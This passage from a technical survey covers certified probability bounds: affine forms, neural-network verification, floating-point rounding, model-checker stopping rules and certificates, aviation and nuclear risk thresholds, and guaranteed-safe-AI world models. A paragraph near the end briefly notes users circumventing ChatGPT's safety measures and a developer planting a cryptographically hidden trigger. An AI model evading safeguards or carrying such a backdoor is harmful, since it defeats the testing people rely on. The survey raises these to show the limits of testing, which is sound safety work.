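| 100 | at least 10³² | 205 s | 0.488 | 5.7 s |

The filter suits the method perfectly because it only adds its inputs and multiplies them by constants. Multiplying two variables requires a new symbol whose dependence on the others is unknown. For xy − x, with x between 2 and 3 and y between 0.5 and 1.5, affine forms only reduced the average width from 1.11 to 0.50. An analyst can do better here by rewriting the expression as x(y − 1), which uses each variable once.

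### Thousands of uncertain draws

Combining the structures of thousands of symbols takes too much computation. *Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by storing only each symbol's range and bounds on its moments, so the exact distributions can remain unknown.

One of their programs models a robot arm that makes 1,000 moves with small random errors in distance and angle. The question is how likely the arm is to end at a horizontal position of 272 or more. None of 100,000 simulated runs got that far, but interval arithmetic can't exclude positions up to 324.3. The affine form of the final position has about 6,900 symbols. Its mean lies between 265.9 and 268.9, and its variance σ² is at most 0.23. After grouping dependent symbols into independent clusters, they apply Bernstein's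 inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that uses the variance:

$$P(X - \mathbb{E}[X] \ge t) \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(\frac{-t^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac23 M t}\Bigr).$$

Here M = 0.104 bounds how far any cluster can be from its mean. Since the mean is uncertain, t has to be measured from the mean's highest possible value, which gives t = 272 − 268.9 = 3.1. The resulting bound is 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, below a threshold of one in a million. The errors in angle follow a normal distribution with the tails cut off. With an ordinary normal distribution, the bound rises to 9 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the chance that some draw falls outside the cut-offs.

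Using moments can also discard too much information. On a polynomial of two random variables, the moment-based method showed that a probability was at most 0.5. *Static Analysis of Programs with Imprecise Probabilistic Inputs* (Adje, Bouissou and colleagues, 2013) had already proved a bound of 0.05 by using p-boxes and subdividing the inputs, though its analysis took nearly 100 seconds instead of 0.01. It also studied a controller that fills a tank. According to the later paper by Bouissou and colleagues, the 2013 analysis wrongly reported that the tank always fills within 26 rounds. The probability that it does not is positive, and the moment-based method shows that it is at most 10⁻⁶.

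### Neural networks

A neural network reuses each input many times, so keeping track of dependence is especially important. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, illustrate this with a very small one. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform, on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the two outputs are the difference and the sum of these units. With each input divided into 1,000 intervals, three methods gave these bounds:

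| Method | Difference ≤ −2 (exactly 0) | Sum ≥ 2 (exactly 0.25) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer structures with intervals | [0, 0.063] | [0.062, 0.502] | 2.4 s |
| Affine forms for the whole input range | [0, 0.251] | [0, 0.751] | 1.2 s |
| Affine forms for each combination of input intervals | [0, 0.000003] | [0.25, 0.251] | 3 s |

Using more intervals would hardly improve the result in the top row. Each hidden unit is at least 1 with probability 0.25, so if the dependence between the units is unknown, the Makarov bound on the sum is 0.5. The method in the middle row tracks the dependence but approximates max(0, ·) over the whole range. The method in the last row approximates it separately on each small piece, where the error is much smaller. The pieces are zonotopes, the symmetric polytopes that affine forms with shared symbols describe, and each has its own probability mass.

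Goubault and colleagues then applied the zonotope method to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They divided each network's five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, making 600,000 combinations. For one network, the method took 46 seconds to show that the probability of a particular output exceeding the other four is at most 0.02. ProbStar, a tool whose probabilities are not fully guaranteed, took 24 minutes on different hardware and estimated the probability at 0.000019. If that estimate is right, the certified bound is about a thousand times too high.

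Because the zonotope method requires independent inputs, Goubault and colleagues also tested intervals combined with a known copula, which they updated after each layer. On the small network, this gave [0.248, 0.252] for the sum, nearly as good as the zonotope result. In deeper networks, the intervals widen with each layer because boxes fit the rotated and sheared regions poorly.

### Describing sets of distributions inside a program

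Analyzing branches and loops requires rules for merging descriptions of states, as well as rules for arithmetic. Abstract interpretation, the theory behind many program analyses, supplies such rules by running a program on descriptions of sets of states. Monniaux (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics*, extends ordinary descriptions, such as a range for each variable, to probabilistic programs, including those that receive outside inputs whose probabilities are unknown.

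For such inputs, it matters what they can depend on. Suppose a program flips a fair coin and fails if an outside input of 0 or 1 matches the result. The probability of failure is 1/2 if the input is fixed before the flip, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the input can depend on the flip. Cousot and Monerau (2012), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, separate a program's probabilistic behaviour from the rest of its behaviour, which lets them extend existing analyses systematically.

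Piotr Mardziel and colleagues designed probabilistic polyhedra for a different problem, deciding whether answering a question would reveal too much about a secret. A probabilistic polyhedron describes distributions using a polytope with bounds on the number of possible values inside it, the probability of each value and the total probability mass. Suppose the secret is a birthday, all 365 days are equally likely, and the policy is that no observer may assign any single day a probability above 0.1. Someone asks whether the birthday falls in the next seven days. If the system answered "yes", each of those days would have probability 1/7, or about 0.14, which breaks the policy. The system must therefore refuse whichever answer is true, because refusing only when it is "yes" would reveal the answer.

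The probability of a particular day given an answer is a posterior, so its upper bound again depends on a lower bound on the mass of the answer. If the analysis can prove only that at least six days are consistent with "yes", the bound is 1/6 instead of 1/7. The system may therefore refuse harmless questions when the analysis is imprecise, but it still won't answer one that breaks the policy.

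## Checking that the computed number is itself sound

The theorems behind certified bounds are about real numbers, but most software calculates with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. Rounding can therefore make software print a false bound even when the theorem it implements is correct. Ordinary bugs and rules that stop a calculation too early can do the same.

### How a small probability gets lost

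The standard format, double precision, stores 53 binary digits. Just below 1, neighbouring doubles are 2⁻⁵³ apart, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. A double can hold a number as small as 10⁻³⁰⁰ to about 16 significant digits, but software loses that accuracy when it computes a small probability as 1 minus a large one.

Suppose a program adds twelve uniform draws from [0, 1], and a sum of at least 11.8 is harmful. The exact probability of harm is 0.2¹²/12!, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The probability of a harmless sum is so close to 1 that it rounds to 1 in double precision. Software that subtracts this rounded value from 1 would return 0, wrongly implying that harm is impossible.

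Formulas that add and subtract large terms are worse. The volume formula in the section on program paths gives the probability that ten draws add up to at most 9.8. If we group its equal terms, the largest is about 10,337, and doubles of that size are 1.8 × 10⁻¹² apart. The probability of a sum above 9.8 is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 64 times smaller than that spacing, so subtracting the formula's result from 1 gives mostly rounding error and may even give a negative number. By symmetry, a sum of at most 0.2 has the same probability, and there the formula has only one nonzero term, 0.2¹⁰/10!, which a double gives almost exactly.

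Rounding errors can accumulate in long sums. In double precision, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. If an analysis adds up a million path probabilities with a total near 1, the error can reach about 10⁻¹⁰. This hardly matters for a threshold of one in a thousand, but the earlier example with unlikely evidence needed a residual mass of 10⁻¹². An analysis that computes the residual mass as 1 minus such a sum cannot certify a value that small, because the rounding error can be larger than the value itself.

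### Rounding in the safe direction

Outward rounding prevents these errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For example, the failing machine from the first section has a failure probability of 1/26, or 0.03846… A computer that keeps only three decimals and rounds to the nearest value would give 0.038, which is false as an upper bound. Outward rounding gives the interval [0.038, 0.039], which contains the true probability. Ordinary processors support rounding in both directions.

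Every step must bound its result in the right direction. For example, an upper bound on 1 − q needs a lower bound on q. Interval arithmetic handles this automatically, as in 1 − [0.961, 0.962] = [0.038, 0.039], but it cannot recover digits lost to rounding. With twelve draws, even if the software rounds only once, the interval for the harmful probability is [0, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶]. This interval contains the true probability, but its upper end is 13 times too high.

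Rational arithmetic stores 1/26 as a pair of whole numbers and never rounds, but these numbers can become very long. For example, the machine's probability of failing within 100 rounds has a 141-digit denominator. Exponentials and normal densities are usually irrational, so the software must first bound each one between two fractions.

It often takes less computation to get an approximate value from an ordinary solver and then check it exactly. Suppose the solver returns 0.0384615 for the machine. The right-hand side of the machine's equation is 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.0384615 = 0.03846152, which is larger than the solver's value, so the check for an upper bound fails. Raising the value to 0.0384616 gives 0.038461568 on the right-hand side, which is no larger than 0.0384616, so 0.0384616 is an upper bound by Park induction.

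Diabolo, by Zaiser and colleagues, also ends with an exact check, but it makes such near misses less likely by tightening the constraints slightly before calling the solver. A small solver error then still leaves the original constraints satisfied. An exact check would also have rejected the negative upper bounds that the polynomial method gave for the pedestrian program.

### Two guaranteed intervals that do not overlap

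The contradictory intervals in the first section were not an isolated case. In the comparison by Beutner and colleagues, these queries gave disjoint results:

| Program | Query | VolComp | GuBPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ex-ckd-epi-s | Q1 | [0.5515, 0.5632] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |
| ex-ckd-epi-s | Q2 | [0.3019, 0.3149] | [0.0003, 0.0004] |
| ex-book-s | Q2 | [0.3365, 0.3848] | [0.4137, 0.4138] |
| ex-book-s | Q1 | [0.6633, 0.7234] | [0.7417, 0.7418] |

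Beutner and colleagues marked the top three rows as contradictory, but the intervals in the last row are disjoint too. The million-run simulation that supported GuBPI's result used Anglican, another probabilistic programming system.

A simulation can settle a disagreement this large. If the probability in the top row were at least 0.5515, a million runs would produce about 550,000 hits or more, give or take about 500. If GuBPI's interval is correct, the expected number is between 300 and 400. But the simulation is a much weaker test of GuBPI's precision. In the third row, a million runs have a typical error of 0.0005, while GuBPI's interval is only 0.0001 wide, so the simulation can show that 0.3848 is too low but can't confirm the fourth decimal of 0.4137.

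Rounding errors in double precision are far too small to explain a gap of 0.55. The more likely cause is a bug or a difference in how the two tools interpret the program or the query. GuBPI has also had a bug, which showed up in its bounds on a normalising constant.

### Does GuBPI round its volumes safely?

GuBPI relies on Vinci to compute polytope volumes. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice* (2018), which describes a competing program called Normaliz, reports that Vinci uses floating-point arithmetic. GuBPI's soundness theorem assumes exact volumes, but a floating-point volume may be slightly too high or too low. Using it for both ends of an interval is safe only if the tool adds a proven margin for the error.

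The errors are not always slight. In *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes* (Enge, 2020), one of Vinci's developers reran a study from 2000 that compared several volume algorithms. The original table of results has six volumes marked as "computed incorrectly". Four came from a method that the developers considered so unstable that they removed it before publishing Vinci. The other two came from a method that adds and subtracts simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. Enge warns that its subtractions can cause "huge cancellations", like those in the formula for ten draws. Vinci's default method has no incorrect volumes in that table, but correct results on 20 test polytopes don't prove that it will be correct on others.

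In low dimensions, Vinci's errors are probably far smaller than the 0.0001-wide intervals in the table above. They would matter for a claim that a probability is below 10⁻¹², or for a long, thin polytope in ten dimensions. In such cases, an analyst can recompute the important volumes in exact arithmetic, for example with LattE.

### Stopping too early

Developers of probabilistic model checkers, which compute probabilities in models with finitely many states, have studied unsound results in particular detail. Many of these tools handle Markov decision processes, in which chance decides some steps and an unspecified choice decides others. For these models, the tools bound the highest or lowest probability over all choices.

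The most common algorithm, value iteration, applies the loop equation repeatedly from 0 and has traditionally stopped when two successive results are close together. Suppose a device fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in each round, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. The probability that it eventually fails is 0.5. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, however, the algorithm stops after the first round, because the result has changed only from 0 to 10⁻⁷, and it reports 10⁻⁷ as if that were accurate to six decimals. If the algorithm tests the relative change instead, it stops after about 912,000 rounds and reports 0.083, which is still far too low.

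Both numbers are valid lower bounds, like any result of unrolling, but they are not close to the true value. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege showed in 2014 that these stopping rules can give arbitrarily wrong results, and proposed interval iteration as a remedy. Interval iteration runs the same calculation from 0 and from 1, and stops when the two results are close to each other. For the device, the gap after n rounds is (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 69 million rounds.

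The upper sequence can stay at 1 where the true probability is 0, as in a state that leads only to itself. Interval iteration therefore first looks for sets of states in which a run can stay forever, and merges or removes them. In 2017 Christel Baier and colleagues extended the method to expected rewards. Unlike probabilities, these are not bounded by 1, so the algorithm must first find a finite upper bound to start from.

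An algorithm that is sound on paper can still go wrong in software. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The published pseudocode for another sound replacement for value iteration has an omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 models in a standard benchmark set. The model checker mcsta has a version of interval iteration for expected rewards that fails to converge on some inputs.

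### An implementation with a machine-checked proof

Arnd Hartmanns showed in 2022 how to make such calculations safe with outward rounding. Kohlen and colleagues proved an implementation correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They began with a proof about real numbers, then replaced each real number with a double that lies on a known side of it, so they did not have to estimate the size of any rounding error.

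Replacing a number with a bound works only for operations that preserve the direction of the bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 × 1. The paper therefore allows only nonnegative numbers, which is enough for probabilities. For comparisons, if an upper bound on a is at most a lower bound on b, then a ≤ b. Otherwise, comparing these bounds doesn't establish the order of a and b.

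The proof does not depend on the stopping rule, since both sequences are valid bounds after any number of rounds. A mistake in that rule could make the interval too wide but not false. But convergence is proven only for real numbers. With outward rounding, the upper sequence stops falling once the change in a round is smaller than the spacing between neighbouring doubles. In tests on 49 problems with between a million and 100 million states, the verified code always narrowed the gap between the bounds to 10⁻⁶, and it was about as fast as the unverified versions.

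The proof doesn't cover every step. Kohlen and colleagues rely on mcsta to read the model and merge the troublesome states. Unverified code also turns each probability, which mcsta stores as a fraction, into two doubles. It converts the numerator and denominator to doubles and then divides them twice, rounding once up and once down. But a double can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, so converting a very large numerator or denominator may round it in the wrong direction before the division starts.

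### Checking the answer instead of the software

The alternative is to leave the software unverified and require a certificate with every answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that work for every finite Markov decision process. For an upper bound, the certificate lists a number for each state. The check again relies on Park induction, confirming in rational arithmetic that applying the loop equation once doesn't raise any of these numbers.

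A lower bound needs more than the reversed check, for the reasons in the section on lower bounds. The certificate also gives each state a number r, which is an upper limit on its distance from the target. In a model without choices, r is 0 at the target, and elsewhere it must be at least 1 more than the smallest r among the possible next states. A state may have a positive lower bound only if its r is finite. A non-target state that leads only to itself would need r ≥ r + 1, so its r must be infinite and its lower bound 0. The reversed check alone would accept a false lower bound of 1 for that state.

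Ordinary interval iteration often fails to produce valid certificates because the numbers hardly change near the end of the calculation, so a rounding error in the last digit can break an inequality. Chatterjee and colleagues found that outward rounding and smoothing both help. Smoothing replaces each number x with γx + (1 − γ)B(x), where B(x) is the usual next value and γ lies between 0 and 1. This slows the calculation, which leaves a margin between x and B(x) that can absorb rounding errors. The best variant combined outward rounding with γ = 0.05.

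Together, this variant and an exact algorithm solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems, by the paper's count. (The paper's two groups of problems, of 366 and 71, add up to only 437.) Producing certificates typically made the exact algorithm at most twice as slow, and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow. A checker that Chatterjee and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL usually took under 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. For models with more than ten million states, producing the certificate usually took longer than the 15-minute limit.

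Developers can keep improving the software that produces certificates without redoing any proof. During this project, checking certificates exposed bugs in the model checker Storm. But the checker needs the whole model as well as the certificate. Unverified code builds that model from its source text and reads the files.

### Rounding inside the analysed program

So far the rounding has been in the analysis. The analysed program rounds too when someone runs it, and then it is no longer quite the program that the theorem describes. Software often draws a normal value by taking a uniform number with a fixed number of binary digits and applying the inverse of the normal distribution function. The largest uniform number below 1 then limits the result:

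| Binary digits | Gap between 1 and the largest uniform number | Largest normal draw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 standard deviations |
| 31 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.1 standard deviations |
| 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.2 standard deviations |

The number of digits can change without any change to the code. When Enge reran the volume study, C's standard random function returned 31-digit numbers, while the logs from 1997 showed 15-digit ones.

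Suppose a program makes a million normal draws, and harm occurs if any of them exceeds 6.3 standard deviations. The true probability of harm is 0.00015, but it is 0 if the draws are computed from 31-bit uniform numbers. The computed probability can also be too high. If a 53-bit generator can return exactly 0, the inverse normal distribution function gives minus infinity. A draw then falls below −8.3 standard deviations with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, about twice the true value, so a tight upper bound for the mathematical program would be false for the running code. A sampler can avoid the cut-off by drawing more random bits whenever the first ones are all 0 or all 1.

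Rounding can also change whether a program stops:

```
x = 0
while x != 1:
    x = x + 0.1
```

With real numbers, this loop stops after ten rounds. In double precision, x goes from 0.9999999999999999 to 1.0999999999999999, and the loop never stops. A lower bound that relies on termination may therefore hold for the mathematical program but not for the code.

If the code models a physical risk, the bound should describe the mathematical program, and the sampler's cut-off is a defect of the simulation. If the code itself will run in a product, the bound has to cover the code's rounding.

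One way to cover it is to prove that the computed result is always within δ of the real one. In the running example,

$$P(\text{computed } x + y \ge 1.8) \;\le\; P(x + y \ge 1.8 - \delta) .$$

Here δ is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which adds less than 10⁻¹⁶ to the bound of 0.02. If the limit δ holds in only 99% of runs, the bound has to include the other 1%, which makes it too large to certify a small threshold. The method doesn't help in the tails of a normal draw, where the computed and real values can differ by any amount. Kohlen and colleagues add that existing tools for bounding rounding errors have little or no support for nested loops.

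### A reviewer's checklist

The quick checks come first, because they may expose an error before anyone starts on the slower ones.

1. Establish whether the claim is about the mathematical program or the running code. For running code, find out how many random digits each draw uses.
2. Look for impossible results, such as a negative upper bound or a lower bound above the upper one. Remove the observations from a program that always stops, and confirm that the interval for its normalising constant contains 1.
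3. Simulate the program, and run a second tool if there is one. Treat a clear contradiction as an error until someone explains it.
4. Ask what made the calculation stop. A small change between rounds is not evidence of accuracy, whereas a small gap between proven lower and upper bounds is.
5. Find every place where the software subtracts nearly equal numbers or adds a long list, and check that it rounds outward there.
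6. List the outside programs that supply solutions, volumes or integrals. For each one, ask for an exact recheck or a proven limit on its error.
7. If there is a certificate, check it in rational arithmetic with separate software, using the coefficients at full precision. The printed certificate for the tortoise and the hare failed by a small margin because of its rounded coefficients.
8. Check the steps before and after the proof, including how the software reads the program, converts its constants and prints the answer. The interval [0.0002, 0.0002] for the carton-packing robot is an example of the last problem, because ordinary rounding to four decimals could hide an upper bound of almost 0.00025.

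## Judging a bound against a very small threshold

A bound can pass every check on that list and still be too large for its purpose. For example, regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Even a bound below the threshold guarantees only that the probability is small enough in the program, which may describe the world wrongly.

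### Which methods can reach 10⁻⁹

Diabolo has already produced a bound close to this threshold. One of Zaiser and colleagues' benchmarks is a retransmission protocol, which resends lost packets up to a limit. Its result has a mean of 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Diabolo took 0.61 seconds to bound this mean between 4.989 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.489 × 10⁻⁹. The result is a non-negative whole number, so by Markov's inequality the upper bound also applies to the probability of a nonzero result. A simulation would need at least two billion runs, on average, to produce one nonzero result. However, the upper bound is about three times the true mean, so it is above a strict threshold of 10⁻⁹ even though the true mean is below it.

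A program can produce such a small number by multiplying moderate probabilities, as when a channel loses the same packet several times in a row. It can also contain a tiny probability that somebody typed in. In that case the analysis only carries that number through to the result, and the proof adds little evidence that the number is right.

Some methods have a floor below which their upper bound cannot fall without much more work or data. For examples from earlier sections, a threshold of 10⁻⁹ requires the following:

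| Method and example | What limits the bound | Requirement for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling a loop that continues with probability 0.48 | Residual mass | 29 rounds |
| Unrolling a loop that continues with probability 0.99 | Residual mass | 2,062 rounds |
| Unrolling a fair random walk that starts one step from its goal | Residual mass | About 6 × 10¹⁷ steps |
| Exploring thirty branches that each go the rare way with probability 0.01 | Unexplored paths | 2.8 million paths |
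| Cantelli's inequality for the upward walk to 100 | Variance of the running time | A deadline of about 775,000 steps |
| Hoeffding's inequality for the same walk | Range of each step | A deadline of 483 steps |
| Probability box from measurements, 95% confidence | Sampling error | About 2 × 10¹⁸ measurements |
| Two safeguards with unknown dependence | The smaller failure probability | One safeguard that meets 10⁻⁹ alone |

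Exponential certificates, like the one for the race between the tortoise and the hare, have no such floor when the program drifts away from failure. Unlikely evidence makes any threshold harder to reach. By the r/Z rule, evidence with probability 10⁻⁶ requires a residual mass of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to compute reliably by subtracting a double from 1.

### From the program to the world

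Suppose an analyst has certified a bound of 10⁻⁹. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

If the model has a 10⁻³ chance of being materially wrong, and a 10⁻² chance of leading to harm if it is, the second term is 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the certified 10⁻⁹. The total probability of harm is therefore about 10⁻⁵, and it would still be about 10⁻⁵ if the analyst proved a bound of 10⁻¹² or even 0. Ord and colleagues use 10⁻³ for both chances in their example and get a total of just over 10⁻⁶.

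With the same 10⁻² chance of harm, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁹ only if the probability that the model is wrong were at most about 10⁻⁷. Nobody has a record of ten million comparable models to support such a figure. The error rates that Ord and colleagues collect are far higher. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database are retracted, and according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries lasted nine years because it affected only very large lists.

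These rates are at best a rough guide to the reliability of a machine-checked proof. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory, the adequacy of the model built on that theory, and the correctness of the calculation. Suppose the three hold with probabilities 0.9999, 0.999 and 0.99, and that calculation errors are independent of the rest. The argument is then unsound with probability 0.011, mostly because of the calculation. Verifying the calculation reduces this to about 0.0011, and only work on the model or the theory can then reduce it much further.

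When the calculated probability of catastrophe is extremely low, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because practically any probability assigned to catastrophe if the argument is unsound will be higher. For risks in general, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that such doubt could lower the probability as easily as raise it.

Even if every argument may be flawed, they say, a second, independent argument helps by shrinking the doubtful part. Two independent arguments that each fail with probability 10⁻³ would both fail with probability 10⁻⁶, which reduces the 10⁻⁵ in the example to about 10⁻⁸. Running GuBPI and VolComp on the same program does not provide two independent arguments, because both results depend on the same model. The second argument needs a different model, and preferably different modellers.

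The values 10⁻³ and 10⁻² are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about estimates of AI risk by comparing them with the warnings engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which also weren't based on large statistical trials. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision has to use rough and contested probabilities. Rough values are often enough to judge a certificate. Even if the guess of 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times too high, the model error still contributes ten times as much as the certified bound.

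The same problem arose over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. The collider may well be safe, but the evidence for its safety then comes almost entirely from the strength of the physical arguments rather than from the size of the exponent.

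### What testing can show

Testing the real system avoids the need for a detailed model, but it takes too long. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, a system runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT). To support a rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05 when λ is 10⁻⁹, so

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \;\approx\; 3 \times 10^9 \text{ hours},$$

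or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that statistical testing therefore cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year.

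In their case for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The formula gives this conclusion a confidence of 63%. At 95% confidence, the same test supports only a rate below one in about 330,000 miles. Both figures hold only if conditions stay the same, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

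Adversaries are a more serious problem because they look for the inputs that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard for a tester to find.

Tests are much more useful for measuring the moderate probabilities that a proof uses. For the packet protocol in the section on certificates, with 1,000 packets, six tries and a loss rate of 1%, the bound on the probability of aborting is 10⁻⁹. An engineer who counts 1,000 losses in 100,000 transmissions can put the loss rate below 1.06% with 95% confidence. This raises the bound only to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, which no feasible test could establish without the proof.

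The result is still sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the loss rate to 2% multiplies the bound by 64, because the protocol aborts only after losing a packet six times. The bound also assumes that losses are independent. If one packet in a million meets an outage that outlasts all six tries, the probability of aborting is about 0.001, a million times the certified figure. The 100,000 test transmissions would probably have shown no such outage.

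### Thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a lower probability for a more severe failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, gives these limits as averages per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Probability, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
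| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

In the last row, the FAA may treat a factor of three as "on the order of", so a bound of 1.489 × 10⁻⁹ per hour could pass.

The threshold of 10⁻⁹ applies to one failure condition for one hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems, dividing 10⁻⁷ by an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, says in its summary of the European guidance that systems accounted for about 10% of serious accidents and that the number 100 was an arbitrary assumption. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours in total, one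 failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.1 times, and 100 such conditions would be expected to occur ten times in total.

According to FAA guidance, a quantitative analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain. Applicants must also justify their assumptions and data and show that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure leads to catastrophe. The FAA relies on disciplined development and checking to address errors in requirements, design and software. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule issued in the same month as the guidance, standardised the criteria for assessing aircraft systems.

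A worked example in the guidance shows how these requirements limit the use of multiplication. It pairs a failure that has probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight with a hidden failure that has probability 0.004. The product is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but the design does not comply because no hidden failure in such a pair may have a probability above 0.001. Another pair has an even smaller product, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, but also does not comply. When its hidden fault is present, one more failure would be catastrophic, and that failure is too frequent. Both limits reduce the damage if one of the two estimates is wrong.

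The FAA also has a cautious rule for missing data. Its guidance lists accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the strongest gusts that the design must withstand. For others, such as air colder than −70 °C, it lists none, and an applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 must justify it. The FAA considers the probability that some evacuation equipment will fail in an emergency impossible to determine, because emergencies vary too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

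The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on risk-informed decisions uses larger benchmarks, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactivity. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a frequency of 10⁻⁴ would mean about two core-damage accidents. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores. Experience can therefore test a benchmark of 10⁻⁴, at least for the industry as a whole, but not one of 10⁻⁹ for a new system.

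### A world model for AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should also have to give quantitative guarantees. Their scheme has a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves a bound relative to both. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 gives sound bounds on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They name probabilistic programs as a promising language for world models and suggest that language models could write the programs for experts to audit.

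They also give a simple allowance for model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and a total risk of 10⁻⁹, ε must be about 10⁻¹². This allowance is pessimistic because it counts every model error as harmful. But it also shows that, even with a proof of perfect safety inside the model, nearly all the difficulty lies in justifying ε.

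Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions, while a world model at least makes its own explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker, because a plan needs accurate predictions only for the course of events it follows, whereas an upper bound on harm has to cover every possible course of events. People might also be unable to audit the system's own model.

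Conservative models are a better way to handle complexity. The world model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier must then prove the bound for every behaviour in the set. The proof stays valid as long as the person's actual behaviour is in the set, so the model is less likely to be wrong. However, the bound is looser, and if the set includes deliberately disabling every safeguard, the upper bound may rise to 1.

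The unit of the threshold also matters. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per action, a system that takes a billion actions a day could cause one harmful outcome a day on average, even though the threshold sounds as strict as the aviation standard.

### Bounding harm over many theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* includes model error in the calculation by considering many theories of the world. Each theory has a prior probability, which observations update to a posterior. A guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

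The proof uses the fact that, if data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average. By a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. The true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound uses a set of theories chosen by ranking them by posterior and keeping each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability.

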